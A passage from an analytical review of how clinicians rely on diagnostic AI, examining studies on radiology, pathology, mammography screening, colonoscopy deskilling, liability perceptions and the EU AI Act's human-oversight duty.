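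The mortality figures do not resolve the question either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report no change in mortality, but their table shows that the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the software was introduced to 5.1% after, a difference well beyond chance. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Because of these changes, there is no good reason to blame the software for the increase, but the figures also cannot show that it was safe.

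### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected flags. In the year the software arrived, the most sceptical 5% rejected about 65% of them or more. The cutoff for this group fell to about 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none.

Chance probably explains some of this variation, because each radiologist sees few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so would see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more. A hospital that compared its radiologists after one year might mistake these differences for differences in trust.

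Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive flags and male radiologists rejected 18.0% (p = 0.037). Years of experience and the number of scans read made no clear difference. The researchers compared radiologists on several characteristics, so a single result with this p-value could easily be a coincidence.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image in the alert. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags, while those who did it for 8% and those who did it for 45% both agreed with about 81%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group tended to ignore the alerts, while the 45% group examined them closely and found reasons to reject them. Another possible explanation is that radiologists who already doubted a flag were more likely to look at the image.

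### What the next scan showed

According to the study's text, 1,375 patients (3.8%) had a second scan within 30 days. (A note under one figure gives 4,095, but the published percentages fit the smaller number.) A second scan might help show whether the radiologist or the software had been right, but the two had disagreed on the first scan for very few of these patients. The percentages correspond to 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot and 26 in whom the radiologist had rejected the software's flag.

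In 54% of the 48, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot on the second scan. This doesn't show that the first diagnosis was wrong, because clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again only 36% of the time.

Of the 26 patients with rejected flags, 17 had a second scan that both the radiologist and the software called clear, which is consistent with the radiologist having been right to reject the flag. In another eight, both found a clot on the second scan. Radiologists may have missed those clots the first time, or the clots may have formed later. Radiologists could again see the software's output when they read the second scans, so those readings were not an independent check.

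### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

Few pathology departments have reported on algorithms in live use. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes one such trial, CONFIDENT-B, at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. The trial involved sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that fluid from a breast tumour reaches. The Utrecht pathologists first look for cancer on H&E slides. If they find none, they order immunohistochemistry, an antibody stain that makes tumour cells stand out and costs about €25 a slide.

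Between September 2022 and May 2023, the department alternated every two weeks between reading the H&E slides with and without a commercial app. The app outlined suspicious areas in red, orange or yellow, with yellow for the least suspicious. The main outcome was how often pathologists needed the stain to find a metastasis.

| | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | 100 | 90 |
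| Specimens with metastases | 25 | 34 |
| Metastases found only with the stain | 10 (40%) | 15 (44%) |
| Micrometastases (under 2 mm) found on H&E | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time on the H&E slides | 3 min 41 s | 6 min 4 s |

The difference between 40% and 44% is small, and it became significant only after the researchers adjusted for metastasis size (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment makes sense, because more of the metastases in the app group were isolated tumour cells, which are the hardest to see. But a result from 59 specimens that depends on an adjustment needs repeating. The times come from only 27 measurements, 23 of which were of the same pathologist.

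The trial also recorded an error of under-reliance. Pathologists using the app missed two micrometastases on the H&E slides. One lay in burnt tissue and was not visible on those slides. The app had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume the pathologist skipped those outlines because yellow ones rarely contain cancer.

The pathologists said they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis, but this is hard to reconcile with the time they took. The app drew about ten outlines per slide, and the timed specimens in the app group averaged 11.7 slides, so the pathologists had about 120 outlines to check in 3 minutes 41 seconds. That is less than two seconds per outline, even if they looked at nothing else on the slides. Three of the four pathologists who completed a survey said they trusted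 the app's output, and the fourth was neutral, but these answers don't show how carefully they checked it.

The trial could not measure over-reliance on false marks, because nobody ordered a stain to confirm a metastasis that a pathologist had diagnosed. The stain could catch missed metastases, and the pathologists knew this. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists might examine the H&E slides more carefully, and so more slowly, without the stain as a backup.

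They nevertheless propose to stop using the stain on apparently negative nodes from patients who had no treatment, such as chemotherapy, before surgery. This would apply to more than half of the patients in the trial. Their main argument is that the app outlined every micrometastasis visible on H&E. But patients depend on what the pathologist finds with the app's help, and the two micrometastases that pathologists missed were found only because of the stain.

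### Prostate biopsies in England

A newer and larger study, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), tested Paige Prostate at three National Health Service (NHS) centres. It covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with the software. Some of the researchers work for Paige.

In one phase, pathologists used the software as a second reader. They completed and locked their report before seeing its output. If the output differed from their diagnosis in ways the protocol specified, the case went to adjudication with a second opinion. This changed 21 of 386 diagnoses (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected the patient's care.

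When the pathologists changed a grade, they often chose a different one from the software's. Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade group, and the published list of cases shows that the final grade matched the software's in only nine of them. In two cases the software suggested a higher grade than the pathologist's, and the final grade was lower. The software's output seems to have been useful mainly as a reason to look again with a colleague. But colleagues who reviewed a random sample of biopsies without any software would probably also have changed some grades, and the study had no such comparison.

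Pathologists may also have done their first reading differently because they knew the software would follow. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. The pathologist instead locked in a benign diagnosis, expecting the software to show whether the stain was needed. The software marked the area, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The case looks like an error that the software corrected, but without the software the pathologist might have ordered the stain.

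The second-reader routine was also slow. One centre abandoned it after 11 cases because of the extra data entry and compulsory adjudication. An ordinary department would not need all of that paperwork, but it would still need time for the second opinions.

In the final phase, pathologists could consult the software whenever they liked. The odds that a case needed immunohistochemistry were 50% to 67% lower than before the software was introduced, depending on the centre. At one centre, reports were ready 30 hours sooner on average. The scoping review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* mentions similar savings on stains in another trial, CONFIDENT P.

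Ordering fewer stains is an improvement only if the software was right in the cases where pathologists decided not to order one. Browning and colleagues cannot fully check this because their reference standard was the final diagnosis, which pathologists made with the software's help.

### A trial of a whole screening programme

The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists screened about half of 105,934 women with AI support, while two radiologists read each of the other women's mammograms without it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

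*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, published in January 2026. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
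|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Sánchez, who gives the detection rates, AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%.

The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the relative difference between 1.55 and 1.76, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues had planned to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The rise in sensitivity is more convincing (p = 0.031). None of the published analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

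MASAI is strong evidence that the whole workflow performs at least as well as double reading, with much less work. It provides little evidence about how much individual radiologists trusted the AI or whether they were right to. The trial randomised women rather than radiologists, and the two groups differed in both the number of readers and whether they had AI support. Screening detected about 75 more cancers in the AI group. That difference could arise if the AI helped radiologists find 75 extra cancers and caused them to miss none, or if it helped them find 95 extra but caused them to miss 20 others because low scores made them less careful.

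A hospital that only wants to know whether to adopt the workflow may not need to tell these apart. The difference matters if the hospital later changes part of the workflow, for example by installing a less accurate algorithm. Radiologists who had been checking low-scoring mammograms carefully would still catch many of its errors, but those who had been relying on the score would not.

MASAI at least included radiologists' real behaviour, whereas simulations rely on assumptions about it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. The study estimated that if the AI read every examination first and only the high-risk ones went on to a radiologist, human reading would fall by about 70% and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would be missed. This estimate assumes that radiologists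 would find the remaining cancers as reliably as they had without the AI.

### Performance when the AI is switched off

Clinicians who use an algorithm for long enough may get worse at working without it. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of this and found only one study, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced software for marking polyps. Nineteen experienced doctors had performed them without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and some in the three months after.

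Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the software's arrival was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The main objection is that nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or a wider trend could have changed between the two periods. A particular concern is that once the software was available, doctors may have used it more often on patients they expected to have adenomas, which would leave patients with fewer adenomas in the group without it.

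The published confidence interval also understates the uncertainty. A simple calculation that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent gives exactly the same interval. But each doctor did many of them, and a few doctors performing worse than usual for three months could account for much of the difference.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may only have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. A reminder might be enough to correct that. A loss of skill would be more serious, because a clinician who can no longer find a lesion alone is also less likely to notice when the algorithm misses one. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the same doctors on recorded colonoscopies before and after they start using the software, and again after a few months without it.

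Nobody appears to have done a similar study with pathologists. The Utrecht trial would not have detected such an effect, because its pathologists switched back to unassisted reading every two weeks.

### Who gets the blame?

Clinicians also have to consider what happens if they overrule the algorithm and are wrong. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan although an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the 282 participants each read one of two randomly assigned versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

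Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. (Penn State describes this as "almost 50% more likely", but the relative increase is closer to 40%.) Both radiologists had made the same mistake with the same warning in front of them, so the jurors were responding to how careful the radiologist seemed. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's output, though experiments have not yet shown that this makes diagnoses more accurate.

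Jurors reading a short case online may decide differently from a real jury that hears experts from both sides. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

The same team had used this case in an earlier experiment, in which jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed. Jurors were also more lenient if they knew how often the AI was wrong. In a later AJMC article, Michael Bernstein, who led the research, says people may believe AI is more accurate than it is.

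These attitudes give radiologists a reason to accept a flag they think is false. If they wrongly reject it, the flag becomes evidence against them. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. Wrongly accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary scan or treatment, but a lawsuit is less likely. Grayson Baird, another member of the team, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and further tests. Fear of liability could therefore have reduced rejections in the embolism study even if radiologists' trust in the software had not changed.

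NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, cited by Sánchez. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. These notes would also let researchers see whether a clinician had a medical reason for agreeing with the algorithm.

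### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

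The duty does not apply to these devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since Qazi and colleagues found automation bias even in clinicians trained in AI. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many of an algorithm's errors clinicians may accept, and it does not require hospitals to give clinicians enough time to check the algorithm's output.
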